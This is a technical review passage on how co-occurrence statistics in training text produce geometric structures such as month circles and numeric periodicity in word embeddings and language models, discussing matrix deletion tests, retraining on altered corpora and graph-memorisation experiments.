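Karkada and colleagues attribute the result to words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane", which occur more often at some times of year than at others. To test this, they built a table from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month–month entries set to zero. The resulting embeddings had the months in the right order, this time including May. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months were no longer in order.

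They also varied the number of helper words. With the 100 most seasonal words, the reconstruction was very good. The error after the best alignment fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helper words. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

The way they chose the seasonal words weakens the ten-word test. They measured each word's affinity with the twelve months in the embeddings, multiplied the affinity with month m by a unit complex number at an angle of 30m degrees, and summed the results. The sum's magnitude is the word's seasonality, and its angle gives the season. A word therefore scores highly if its affinities rise and fall once a year in calendar order, which is the pattern the test then recovers.

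A useful control would be to repeat the selection with steps of 150 degrees. This would pick the words that best fit the five-cycle star of the previous section, and among 25,000 words some will fit fairly well by chance. If ten of those words produced a clean star, the original ten-word result would be weak evidence about the calendar. The random-word result is better evidence, since nobody picked those words for their fit. The deletion from the full table doesn't require selecting any helper words.

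### Season as a latent variable

To explain the result, Karkada and colleagues propose a model in which the time of year, t, affects many words at once. Word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at zero, falls off symmetrically on both sides and averages zero over the year. Apart from their shared dependence on t, the words occur independently. Averaging over the year then gives

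P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K(Δ) is the yearly average of g(u)g(u + Δ).

Suppose g is a cosine with height 0.5, so each word is 50% more common than usual at its peak and 50% less common half a year later. K is then a cosine with height 0.125. Two words with the same peak co-occur 12.5% more often than chance, and two words with opposite peaks co-occur 12.5% less often. The same rule applies to "January" and "ski" as to "January" and "February". The month–month counts are therefore a small part of a much larger pattern, and deleting them leaves the rest in place.

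This version of the model includes only season. An appendix adds yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural, and assumes that they affect co-occurrence independently of season. The seasonal modes are then at right angles to the attribute modes, so the circle still appears. Real words mix season with other attributes ("hurricane" suggests particular places as well as a time of year), but the circle appears in the full Wikipedia table despite this mixing.

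### Why a small edit cannot turn a large mode

A mode is an eigenvector, so its value at January is a weighted sum of its values at all the words, divided by the eigenvalue. If N words are seasonal and twelve of them are months, deleting the month–month entries removes only twelve of the N terms for seasonal words from that sum.

The size of the effect can be calculated in a small example. In it, N seasonal words are spaced evenly around the year, with the months among them at steps of 30 degrees, and the matrix entry for two words is the cosine of the angle between them. A constant factor would cancel out. Before the edit, a cosine wave and a sine wave have eigenvalue N/2, all other modes have eigenvalue zero, and every word lies on one circle.

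After the edit, let the cosine mode be x cos θ at the months and y cos θ at the other words. The squared cosines add up to 6 over the months and to b = (N − 12)/2 over the other words. The eigenvector equation becomes

λx = by for the months

λy = 6x + by for the other words

Eliminating λ gives 6r² + br − b = 0 for the ratio r = x/y. The positive solution, which belongs to the larger eigenvalue, is

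r = 2 ÷ [1 + √(1 + 24/b)]

The sine mode gives the same ratio, so the months still form a perfect circle, with r times the radius of the other words' circle. With N = 120, the ratio is 0.91. The entry for January and July in the edited table is 0, but their vectors have an inner product of −0.83, fairly close to the original −1. With N = 24, half the seasonal words are months and the ratio falls to 0.62. With N = 12, the months are the only seasonal words, so the whole table is zero and the circle vanishes.

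The general result behind this is the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far an edit can turn an eigenvector. The limit grows in proportion to the size of the edit and shrinks in proportion to the eigengap, the distance from the mode's eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour, as *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) explains. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that uses only the gap in the original matrix, so an experimenter can calculate the limit before making the edit:

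sin(angle) ≤ 2 × size of edit ÷ eigengap

Here the size of the edit is the largest factor by which the matrix of changes can stretch a vector. The cosine and sine modes share an eigenvalue, so the gap between them is zero and the formula for a single eigenvector does not apply. Yu and colleagues also give a bound for whole subspaces, and the relevant gap for the plane these two modes span is N/2. The edit has size 6, so the bound is sin(angle) ≤ 24/N.

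| Seasonal words (N) | Months' radius relative to other words | Actual turn of the plane | Davis–Kahan limit | Turn that would erase the months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 99% | 0.06° | 1.1° | 5.7° |
| 120 | 91% | 1.6° | 11.5° | 18.4° |
| 60 | 83% | 4.1° | 23.6° | 26.6° |
| 36 | 73% | 7.9° | 41.8° | 35.3° |
| 24 | 62% | 13.3° | no limit | 45° |
| 12 | no circle | – | – | – |

Karkada and colleagues argue from this theorem that, as N grows, the eigengaps grow while the edit stays at 12 × 12 entries, so the leading modes stop moving. This holds for the modes as a whole, but not necessarily for the months, which account for only 12 of an eigenvector's 25,000 entries. A tiny rotation of the eigenvector could in principle erase those entries. The last column of the table shows how large a rotation that would take. In this example, the theorem rules out complete erasure only for N above 48,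 although the months in fact keep most of their radius at values of N well below 48.

For real text, we would want a bound on the change in individual entries. *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) gives a version of Davis–Kahan that bounds the largest such change. Some of the sharper results it reviews assume that the edit is random noise. The month edit is not random, because the deleted block contains the same wave as the mode.

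A rough limit on the rotation can still be calculated for Wikipedia. No entry of M* exceeds 2 in absolute value, so zeroing a 12 × 12 block changes the matrix by at most 24 in norm, and a mode with an eigengap far above 48 can barely rotate. The seasonal modes may have much smaller eigengaps, since they sit among about a thousand retained modes for all sorts of topics. Mixing with other retained modes would do little harm, because they all stay in the embedding and PCA on the months can still find the pattern. Mixing with the discarded modes would damage the circle, but the experiment's result suggests that little of this happened.

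### Analogies after sentence deletion

An earlier study changed the training text itself, rather than a matrix as in the month edit, and trained a new network each time. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) asked whether word2vec can complete analogies such as "Paris is to France as Lisbon is to what?" when Lisbon and Portugal never appear together in its training text.

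Their main corpus had 3 billion words of web text. They trained on 80% of its sentences and held the rest in reserve. For each relation, such as capital and country, they deleted every sentence that contained one of the test pairs. A stricter deletion, which is closer to the month edit, removed every sentence with *any* two words from the relation's vocabulary, so that Lisbon also never appeared with Madrid or France.

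Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer. To control for this, Chiang and colleagues replaced each deleted sentence with two sentences from the reserve, one containing each word. They trained 184 embedding models in all. The table gives the percentage of analogies the models completed correctly on two standard test sets and on some of the relations in them.

| Test | Original text | Test pairs deleted | Test pairs deleted, sentences replaced | Any two words deleted | Any two words deleted, sentences replaced |
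|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google set, average | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Nationality adjectives | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
| BATS set, average | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| Person and occupation | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |

Most of the ability remained without any direct co-occurrence, but under the strictest deletion with replacement, the Google average fell by about a sixth and the score for capitals by about a third. The errors were often near misses. For example, after deletion, the model's best answers for the capital of Spain were Barcelona and Valencia, and Madrid came fifth.

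The occupation row shows why the control matters. The stricter deletion cut accuracy from 45.1% to 12.0% without replacement, but only to 34.9% with it. Most of the drop therefore came from having less text about those people and occupations, not from losing the direct links. An experiment that deletes month sentences from a training corpus will need the same control.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this robustness in the same way as the month circle's, with yes-or-no attributes in place of the season. In their model, each word has d attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The PMI table then has at most d + 1 modes with non-zero eigenvalues, even if it covers thousands of words. The mode for "feminine" takes one value on all feminine words and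 the opposite value on all others. Very many entries in the table carry this mode, and Korchinski and colleagues calculate that removing the few for king–queen and man–woman leaves it nearly unchanged.

Chiang and colleagues tested analogies rather than circles or curves, and they used word2vec, which learns only from words within a short window of each other. Their experiment makes it more plausible that the month circle would survive if co-occurrences between months were deleted from the text itself, but it doesn't show whether the circle would survive in a language model.

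### What follows when two sources are redundant

The rest of the table can produce the circle without the month–month counts, but those counts are also enough on their own. Storan and colleagues obtained a month circle from the 12 × 12 month table alone, using 17 million words of Wikipedia. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart, compared with a predicted 30.

If two redundant sources produce the circle, deleting either one leaves it in place, and someone who ran only single deletions could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Deleting both sources together avoids this error. The closest existing test is the number-word test, in which the month–month entries were zero and the only other words had no seasonal pattern. The months lost their order in that test, but the table had only 29 words.

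The more serious limitation is that Karkada and colleagues trained no language model in these tests. They computed the embeddings directly from M*, as they did for their plots, so the tests can show which entries of M* matter but could not have revealed a source of the geometry outside M*.

If someone removed the co-occurrences between months from a language model's training text and the circle persisted, the seasonal words might be the reason, as in the matrix. But so might word order or numerical dates, which pair counts capture poorly. The result would be evidence against the narrow claim that the circle depends on month–month counts, but hardly any evidence against the other explanations.

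### Edits that could break the circle

A better experiment needs an edit for which the spectral account predicts a change. The simplest is to delete the month–month counts, then increasing numbers of seasonal words as well. In the worked example, reducing the number of seasonal words from 120 to 60, 36, 24 and 12 lowers the months' relative radius from 91% to 83%, 73%, 62% and zero. Deleting equally frequent words that have no season should not have this effect. However, random words also helped to restore the months' circle, which suggests that much of the vocabulary has faint seasonal associations. If the circle survived the deletion of a hundred obviously seasonal words, that would therefore be only weak evidence against the spectral account.

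Alternatively, the experimenter can leave the seasonal words alone and weaken their link to particular months. In a chosen share of the passages that mention only one month, the experimenter replaces that month's name with one drawn at random according to the months' usual frequencies. This preserves the frequencies and leaves the other words in place. With the month–month counts deleted and N = 120, randomising half the names reduces the predicted radius from 91% to 49%, and randomising all of them reduces it to zero. The predicted curve is a useful comparison because a language model that infers the calendar in some other way might keep its circle until very little evidence was left.

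The experimenter can also replace the month names by a fixed rule. Swapping February with June, March with November, May with September and August with December turns the calendar into the step-five ring of the previous section. If the experimenter makes these swaps only in passages that mention one month, and deletes passages that mention several, the spectral account predicts the five-cycle star.

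If the passages that mention several months stay in the corpus unchanged, the two sources conflict, and the cosine example predicts that the number of embedding dimensions would determine which pattern a plot of the months mainly showed. With N = 120, the five-cycle plane has an eigenvalue of 59 and the one-cycle plane an eigenvalue of 6. A two-dimensional embedding keeps only the star. A four-dimensional one keeps both patterns, with the star making up 45% of the variance among the months and the calendar circle 55%.

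| Edit | If month–month counts alone produce the circle | If the whole table does | If the model uses spelling or earlier training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete month–month counts | Circle disappears | Circle stays, slightly smaller | Circle stays | Run on the matrix, where the circle stayed |
| Also delete seasonal words in doses | No circle at any dose | Circle shrinks with the dose | Circle stays | Only the reverse, adding helper words to small tables |
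| Delete month–month counts and randomise single months | No circle at any dose | Circle shrinks to nothing | Circle stays | No published run found |
| Swap single months, keep passages with several | Calendar circle | Star, or star and circle together | Calendar circle | No published run found |

A network trained from scratch on text with the month names consistently swapped would learn the swapped calendar whether it relied on pair counts or on other information in the words around a month. The swap can rule out spelling, earlier training and month–month counts alone as the cause of the geometry, but it cannot separate pair counts from the other information in a passage. To do that, the experimenter has to change the counts while keeping that information, or change the information while keeping the counts. Work on language models has begun with a simpler target than the months, by retraining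 on text with resampled number tokens.

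## Retraining language models on altered text

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained language models from scratch on web text while altering what the models could learn about numbers. Numbers are a convenient target because there are many more of them than months and a program can find them in a corpus without error. The base model was a transformer with about 300 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The tokenizer gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token. The data experiments kept the architecture and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) fixed.

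### Peaks and remainders

The first measure looks for patterns that repeat along the number line. With e(n) for the embedding of the number n and N = 1,000, the Fourier transform at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

and its squared length is the power at that frequency. A peak at ν = 1/10 means that the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. All the ready-made models that Fu and colleagues examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, from GloVe and GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3.

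The second measure is a linear probe, a logistic regression that predicts the remainder of n after division by T from the vector e(n). For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. The score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) ÷ (1 − 1/T)

Chance performance scores 0% and perfect classification scores 100%. The embeddings have 1,024 dimensions and there are only 1,000 numbers, so a linear rule could fit almost any labelling of the numbers it was trained on. The researchers therefore scored each probe on a held-out tenth of the numbers.

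On unaltered text, the model's kappa was 96.1 for T = 2, 63.5 for T = 5 and 85.4 for T = 10. The T = 10 score means that the probe got 87% of last digits right. Reducing those answers modulo 5 would give the right remainder at least 87% of the time, a kappa of at least 84, yet the probe trained directly on T = 5 reached only 63.5. That probe has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 in the same class, which is hard for a linear rule if their vectors lie far apart. Kappa therefore measures how the vectors are arranged, and a low score does not prove that the information is missing.

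### Four ways to disturb the numbers

| Condition | What it removes | What it preserves | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Everything | 85.4 |
| Isolate-k | Attention between numbers, beyond groups of k | The text, and some words around each number | 45.0 (k = 1), 53.0 (k = 2), 77.2 (k = 8) |
| Context length ℓ | All links between separate windows of ℓ tokens | The text, and links within a window | 40.6 (ℓ = 2), 47.4 (ℓ = 4), 51.7 (ℓ = 8), 72.0 (ℓ = 64) |
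| Swap Numbers | The match between numbers and the words around them | All other words, and the order of numbers in a run | 28.8 |
| Unigram Replace | Every link between a particular number and its context | All other words, and each number's overall frequency | Chance |

The first two perturbations leave the text unchanged. Isolate-k cuts each training sequence into segments with at most k number tokens and blocks attention between segments. The cuts fall halfway between numbers, so each number keeps some words on both sides. The context-length condition instead cuts the sequence into windows of equal length.

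The other two change the text. Swap Numbers replaces all the number tokens in a sequence, in order, with a run of number tokens from elsewhere in the corpus. Unigram Replace draws every number token independently from the overall distribution of number tokens.

The Fourier spectra stayed nearly the same in all conditions, including Unigram Replace. The probe scores fell by very different amounts, which suggests that the geometry has two sources, the words near a number and the other numbers near it. Isolate-1 removes the second source and Swap Numbers mostly removes the first. Each lowered the probe scores a lot, and Unigram Replace, which removes both sources, reduced them to nothing. Numbers therefore differ from the months in the matrix test, where the circle remained after all month–month counts were deleted.

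Both edits, however, change more than their names suggest. In a passage dense with numbers, Isolate-1 produces very short segments, so it also removes context. It separates the tokens of longer numbers, such as four-digit years, so some of the apparent interaction between numbers may be interaction between tokens of the same number. Swap Numbers preserves the order of the numbers but not their spacing, so two numbers that were three words apart in the original document may be a hundred words apart in the new one.

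Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model and the Unigram Replace model on addition with six and nine digits, and the original model learned much faster. This is weak evidence that the geometry itself helps, because resampling also destroyed everything else the text could teach about numbers.

### Why the peaks survive

The spectral account cannot explain any peaks in the number representations of a model trained on Unigram Replace text. After resampling, the numbers differ only in frequency, which M* ignores, so all thousand have the same row in M*, apart from sampling noise. A network that followed only M* would give them all the same vector, which would produce no peaks.

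Fu and colleagues show that the list of number frequencies has spectral peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even without a network, presumably because writers favour round numbers. These peaks can enter the embeddings because the model uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, scoring each candidate by the inner product of its vector with the current activation. With resampled numbers, the ideal scores of n and m differ by log(pₙ/pₘ) in every context, where pₙ is the share of n among all number tokens. The embeddings can produce this difference with a single direction whose coordinate is log pₙ, and this coordinate inherits the periodic pattern of the frequencies.

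A pattern with period 10 can fail to separate numbers by their last digit. For example, each number from 0 to 999 could have a single coordinate, the sum of its last digit and the number formed by the digits before it, so that 437 becomes 43 + 7 = 50. The last digit produces a peak at period 10 with a hundred times the power of neighbouring frequencies. But 437 shares the value 50 with nine other numbers, from 500, 491 and 482 down to 419, and each of the ten has a different last digit. The thousand numbers share 109 values, and a classifier can be right about only one number at each value, so its accuracy in identifying the last digit cannot exceed 10.9%. Multiplying the number formed by the earlier digits by 0.005 before adding turns 437 into 7.215 and separates the last digits into ten bands, but leaves the power at period 10 exactly the same.

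The general argument splits the variance of the embeddings in two. Between-class variance is the variance of the class averages, where a class is all numbers with the same remainder. Within-class variance is the scatter of the numbers around their class average. Fu and colleagues prove that

between-class variance = Φ ÷ N

where Φ is the total power at period T and its harmonics (the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T). If Φ is zero, all class averages coincide. They conclude that no linear probe can then beat chance. That is right for logistic regression, whose best fit ignores the vectors when the averages coincide. It is not quite right for every linear rule: with three even numbers at 0, 0 and 3 and three odd numbers at 1, the averages agree, but a cut at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly.

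By the second half of the theorem, a large Φ guarantees nothing. The proof uses the same kind of coordinate as the example above, the last digit times A plus the earlier digits times B. When T = 10, the proof requires B to exceed 9A. The power at period 10 is then less than 1.24 times that of its neighbours, so there is hardly a visible peak. The example, where A = B, fails in the same way but has a clear peak.

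What the power leaves out is the direction of the scatter. Let S_B and S_W be the matrices of between-class and within-class variance. The best single direction for a linear probe has a ratio of between-class to within-class variance equal to the largest eigenvalue of S_W⁻¹S_B. This lies between

Φ ÷ [N(T − 1)λmax] and Φ ÷ [Nλmin]

where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S_W. The bounds differ by a factor of (T − 1)λmax/λmin. In an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, Fu and colleagues measured λmax/λmin at 8,569. For T = 10, the Fourier power therefore fixes the separability only to within a factor of about 77,000.

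### Same text, different networks

The LSTM is the clearest case of peaks without separability. It had more power at period 10 than the transformer, and its probe scores were near zero for every T. With the data unaltered, the architecture and optimiser gave these scores for the last digit:

| Model | Muon optimiser | AdamW optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
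| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | – | Near 0 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer recurrent networks than the LSTM. Reducing the LSTM to four layers made no difference, but adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's score to 39 and cut λmax/λmin to 1,048. The text statistics were the same throughout, so they cannot be sufficient for the geometry, and a claim that they cause it has to specify the kind of network.

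Two word-embedding methods provide a more direct comparison with the spectral account. On the same 10 billion tokens, word2vec scored 29.3, and embeddings from positive PMI, a version of PMI with negative values set to zero, scored 27.1. A transformer limited to two tokens at a time scored 40.6, although it could learn only which token follows which. Pair counts may therefore contain more information about the geometry than word2vec extracts, provided they record which token comes first, which M* does not. Differences in training could also explain the gap. The full transformer scored 85.4, far above both of these standard factorisations of pair counts.

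Some of the same geometry can form with almost no help from pair counts. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition problems with up to nine digits. The tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so each group of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. Probes for T = 2, 5 and 10 became nearly perfect with both optimisers. In the last group of a long sum, one addend alone gives no information about the answer, because the other addend is equally likely to take any value, so the information is in triples rather than pairs. Here the demands of the task, one of the rival explanations, produced the geometry. When every addend and every sum fitted into one token, the probes stayed near chance. In base 15, the separable remainders were those modulo 3, 5 and 15. If a trained model represents numbers separably, that geometry could therefore have come from text statistics, from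 arithmetic in its training data, or from both.

### Rules for altering a corpus

The survival of the peaks is another reason to preserve unigram counts, or how often each word occurs. Resampling from the overall distribution and exchanging words between documents both preserve these counts. Deleting sentences makes words rarer, so it needs a control for that, as in the analogy experiment of Chiang and colleagues.

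Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, show how to build such a control, although they measured grammar rather than geometry. They trained transformers with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences containing it and estimated which remaining sentences most influenced the model's judgements about it. Then they deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences and retrained. For the control, they instead deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar average word frequency. Accuracy fell further than in the control for all 15 phenomena, by a median of about 12 percentage points.

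Each retrained model had the same initial weights, data order and training settings as its reference model, so the deletion was the only planned difference within a pair. Dai and colleagues repeated this for five reference models. If the deletion had no effect, each pair's result would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of all five going in the predicted direction would be 1/32, or about 3%. With three pairs, the chance would be 1/8, so this test could not reach the usual 5% threshold.

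Fu and colleagues average each kappa over 30 probe runs, from three random seeds and ten divisions of the numbers. They do not report how much kappa varies between language models retrained from different initial weights. Such variation is unlikely to explain a drop from 85.4 to 28.8, but it could easily explain the difference between Isolate-1 (45.0) and context length 4 (47.4).

Changing one statistic at a time is hard, as the side effects of Isolate-1 and Swap Numbers show. A fairer comparison for Isolate-1 would cut the text at random places into segments of the same lengths. Both models would then lose the same amount of context, but only the Isolate-1 model would train on text where numbers never appear together. It also helps to check geometry that the edit should not affect. When Dai and colleagues deleted the evidence for one phenomenon, accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on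 that phenomenon and 0.3 points on any other. For an edit to numbers, the geometry of the months could serve as this check.

The experimenter should also recompute M* from the altered corpus before training. This checks that only the intended entries changed, and it gives the new predicted modes. If the intervention limits attention, the count should leave out pairs that the limit blocks. For Isolate-k, this means counting only pairs within a segment, because the text itself is unchanged and a count over all of it would show no edit.

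An experimenter who has the matrix can also calculate the effect of a partial edit. Resampling a share q of the number tokens multiplies the departures from the common baseline by 1 − q for number–word pairs and by (1 − q)² for number–number pairs. At q = ½, they fall to a half and a quarter of their original size. Fu and colleagues tested only q = 1, where the spectral account and any other account based on context both predict that separability disappears. Intermediate values of q would test whether the geometry shrinks as the modes of M* do.

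### From word statistics to deep layers

These retraining results concern the embedding table, where a network first looks up each token's vector. Most of the geometry that researchers plot comes from deeper layers, and attention is one way for word statistics to reach them. An attention head adds to each token's vector a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens up to that point. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages these weights over a corpus. The result for each head is a table, called the attention mean field, which lists the average weight that a token such as "October" gives to "cold", "was" and every other common token.

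They then ran the network without any text. Starting from the embeddings, they updated each token's vector with the averaged attention, applied the rest of the layer, and passed the result to the next layer. After centring, they compared the resulting vectors with the true average vectors for the 1,000 most common tokens. The mean cosine similarity across layers was 0.907 in GPT-2, 0.830 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.816 in Qwen-3-14B.

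To test whether simple word counts could replace the averaged attention, Adler and colleagues substituted the frequency of co-occurrence within five words. The cosine fell to 0.834 in GPT-2 and 0.724 in Gemma. A version that processed each token without context reached 0.797 and 0.686, so co-occurrence added less than 0.04 in each model, and most of the match came from the embeddings and weights. In Qwen, the co-occurrence version scored only 0.258, which the researchers attribute to a numerical instability in the first layer.

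If attention on average follows co-occurrence, each layer blends the vectors of words that occur together, similar to the local averaging on the ring of months. A geometry based on co-occurrence could then persist or grow with depth. Early in training, average attention seems to account for nearly all of attention's effect. In three Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters), replacing the attention of common tokens with a mean-field estimate for each context left the prediction error almost unchanged up to about step 100.

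All this evidence about the training data is correlational. Adler and colleagues altered no corpus and measured the attention averages in networks that had already learned from text, so the similarity between those averages and word counts could have other causes. Estimating the averages in models trained on text with the original numbers and on text with swapped numbers would show whether editing the text changes the averages, and whether the deeper geometry changes with them.

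### Months and places

No published study appears to have retrained a language model on text with altered month or place statistics. Fu and colleagues name days and months as a next step. Karkada and colleagues tested the effect of deleting the month–month counts, but only on a matrix.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment that trains from scratch, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia, and the network compressed it to 1,000 numbers. The network's vectors for the months formed a circle, as did a PCA of the month columns in the data. Word order and earlier training cannot explain the circle, because the input omitted word order and the network had no earlier training. But the researchers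 did not alter the month statistics and retrain, so the match remains a correlation.

One experiment varied the size of an autoencoder trained on artificial data with twelve features correlated in a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each its own axis. As with the LSTM, the same statistics led to different geometry, so a retraining experiment on months has to keep the width of the network fixed.

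The design mostly follows the number experiment and uses four models. The first trains on the original text. The second trains with attention between month names blocked, which removes the month–month links. The third trains on text with month names exchanged between documents, which removes most of the links to seasonal words. The fourth trains on text with every month name resampled, which removes both kinds of link. If the two kinds are redundant for months, as the matrix results suggest, the circle should survive in the second and third models and disappear in the fourth. If they are not, it should weaken in all three, as the separability of numbers did.

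The retraining is small enough to run on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one run the size of the number experiment takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or half a day at 40% of the chip's rated speed. Four conditions with five seeds each would take about eleven days. Editing the text needs more care than it did for numbers. A program that resamples months must leave "May" unchanged where it is a verb, and one that resamples US states should swap only names with the same number of tokens, because token count already dominates the geometry of the states in Gemma 2 2B.

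## Training models on a chosen graph

Edits to ordinary text tend to change more than the statistic they target. An experimenter can avoid this by creating the training data from scratch. The experimenter chooses a graph, gives every node its own token, trains a new network on pairs of linked nodes or on walks along the links, and compares the resulting node vectors with the graph's modes. Because the tokens are arbitrary symbols and the network starts from random numbers, neither spelling nor earlier training can explain the geometry, which leaves the graph, the training task and the learning process as possible causes.

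### Memorising a graph one edge at a time

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to memorise graphs from their edges alone. Each training example was two tokens long, a node followed by one of its neighbours, so no example contained two non-adjacent nodes. The small graphs were a cycle of 15 nodes, a 4-by-4 grid, a "path-star" of four paths that meet at a root, and an irregular graph in two separate pieces. Training continued until the network gave every node's neighbours higher probabilities than any other token.

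The models were a one-layer transformer, a small Mamba (a recurrent network) and a plain linear network with one trainable matrix between its input and output. The training data recorded only whether two nodes were linked, but in all three models the node vectors also reflected how far apart unlinked nodes were in the graph. On the cycle, for instance, the similarity between two nodes' vectors in the transformer fell gradually as the number of edges between them increased, all the way to the far side of the ring.

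A plot that shows a ring is weak evidence for this kind of global order. Suppose each node on a twelve-node ring has a vector with a 1 for each of its two edges and zeros elsewhere. Neighbours have an inner product of 1 and all other pairs have 0, so the vectors contain only local information. A plotting method that works from nearest neighbours, such as UMAP or Isomap, could still draw a ring. In PCA, the lowest-frequency pair of waves would account for 37% of the variance, against 100% for a true circle. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn about this problem and supplement their plots with tables of cosine similarity and projections onto the graph's modes.

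Global order also appeared in much larger graphs. On path-stars with up to 50,000 nodes, a 12-layer transformer trained only on edges placed the vector for a path's last node closer to that path's first node than to the first nodes of other paths, even though the two nodes had never appeared in the same example. After extra training on three quarters of the paths, a network could predict the first node from the last node on held-out paths with up to 100% accuracy. A transformer whose embeddings stayed frozen at random values failed to learn this task in 50,000 passes through the data. The geometry probably helps with path-finding, although freezing the embeddings also removes other ways to learn.

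### Why only the slowest waves remain

To explain the geometry, Noroozizadeh and colleagues analysed a simpler model based on Node2Vec, a method that trains each node's vector to predict nearby nodes. In their version the only parameters are one table of vectors, V, and the training pairs are again the edges. The model gives node j a probability P(i, j) of following node i, in proportion to the exponential of their vectors' inner product. Each training step changes the table by

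ΔV = ηCV, with C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and D⁻¹A lists the true probability of each neighbour. Modes of C with positive eigenvalues grow in V, and those with negative eigenvalues shrink.

Suppose the initial vectors are long and nearly perpendicular. For each node, the model then predicts that same node, so P is close to the identity matrix and, on the ring of twelve months, C is close to −L, the negative of the Laplacian. The once-a-year waves shrink at a rate of 0.268 and the alternating pattern at a rate of 4. As the vectors become less perpendicular, the model spreads its predictions over neighbouring months and the eigenvalues of C rise towards zero. The eigenvalues for the once-a-year waves reach zero first, so those waves stop shrinking while the others continue to fade.

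This process can stop when the months lie on a perfect circle with a squared radius of about 4.07, because the eigenvalue of C for the once-a-year waves is then zero. At that radius, the twice-a-year waves have an eigenvalue of −0.15 and all faster waves have more negative ones, so every other wave fades, however many dimensions the vectors have. This agrees with the experiments, in which Node2Vec models with 100 dimensions used only two of them for the cycle.

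The general argument assumes nearly perpendicular initial vectors, roughly equal degrees, vectors of similar length and a nearly symmetric P. It also assumes that turning inner products into probabilities preserves the modes and their order. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this in their small graphs but did not prove it, and they call their proofs highly informal. On a ring, P is circulant, so the waves remain its modes, but an irregular graph's modes may not be preserved.

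The result also changes the spectral account that Karkada and colleagues derived for word2vec. Their squared-error approximation keeps as many positive modes as the vectors' dimensions allow. With enough dimensions to keep them all, it would give the slowest pair of waves only 48% of the variance when applied to the adjacency matrix of the 15-node cycle. The Node2Vec model, trained with the cross-entropy loss that language models use, gave that pair nearly all of the variance. Different losses can therefore produce different geometry from the same graph, even when the modes are the same.

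### Adding self-links to the data

The transformer's geometry was less tidy than Node2Vec's, and some networks produced a zigzag, with linked nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. The month circle suggests that the zigzag corrects an error. At its resting point, the simple model gives a month a 41% chance of following itself and each neighbour a 24% chance, although in the data a month never follows itself. A fast alternating wave with a negative eigenvalue can correct this. Networks with a middle matrix or a separate output table can represent such negative modes, unlike the single-table model.

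On the 15-node cycle, the fastest waves have an adjacency eigenvalue of −1.96, which is larger in magnitude than the slowest waves' 1.83. Adding a self-link to every node, so that some training pairs repeat the same token, raises every eigenvalue by 1, to −0.96 for the fastest waves and 2.83 for the slowest. The spectral account therefore predicts that self-links will weaken the zigzag and strengthen the smooth circle.

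Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the linear network with and without self-links, keeping the learning rate, initial scale and other settings the same. Adding self-links largely removed the zigzag. This is the most direct evidence in their study that the graph's spectrum affects the geometry, because they changed only the data and the leading modes changed as predicted. Self-links alter the task slightly, since the network must also learn to repeat a token, but this change is the same for every node and so contains no information about the order of the ring.

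### The same edges fit a lookup table

A network could also memorise the edges without arranging the nodes at all. Write Φ(u) for the vector of node u. In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call associative memory, the score for v as the neighbour of u is

Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v)

where the vectors are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular, and the matrix W stores the list of edges. In geometric memory, the score is simply Φ(u)·Φ(v), so the arrangement of the vectors has to hold the information.

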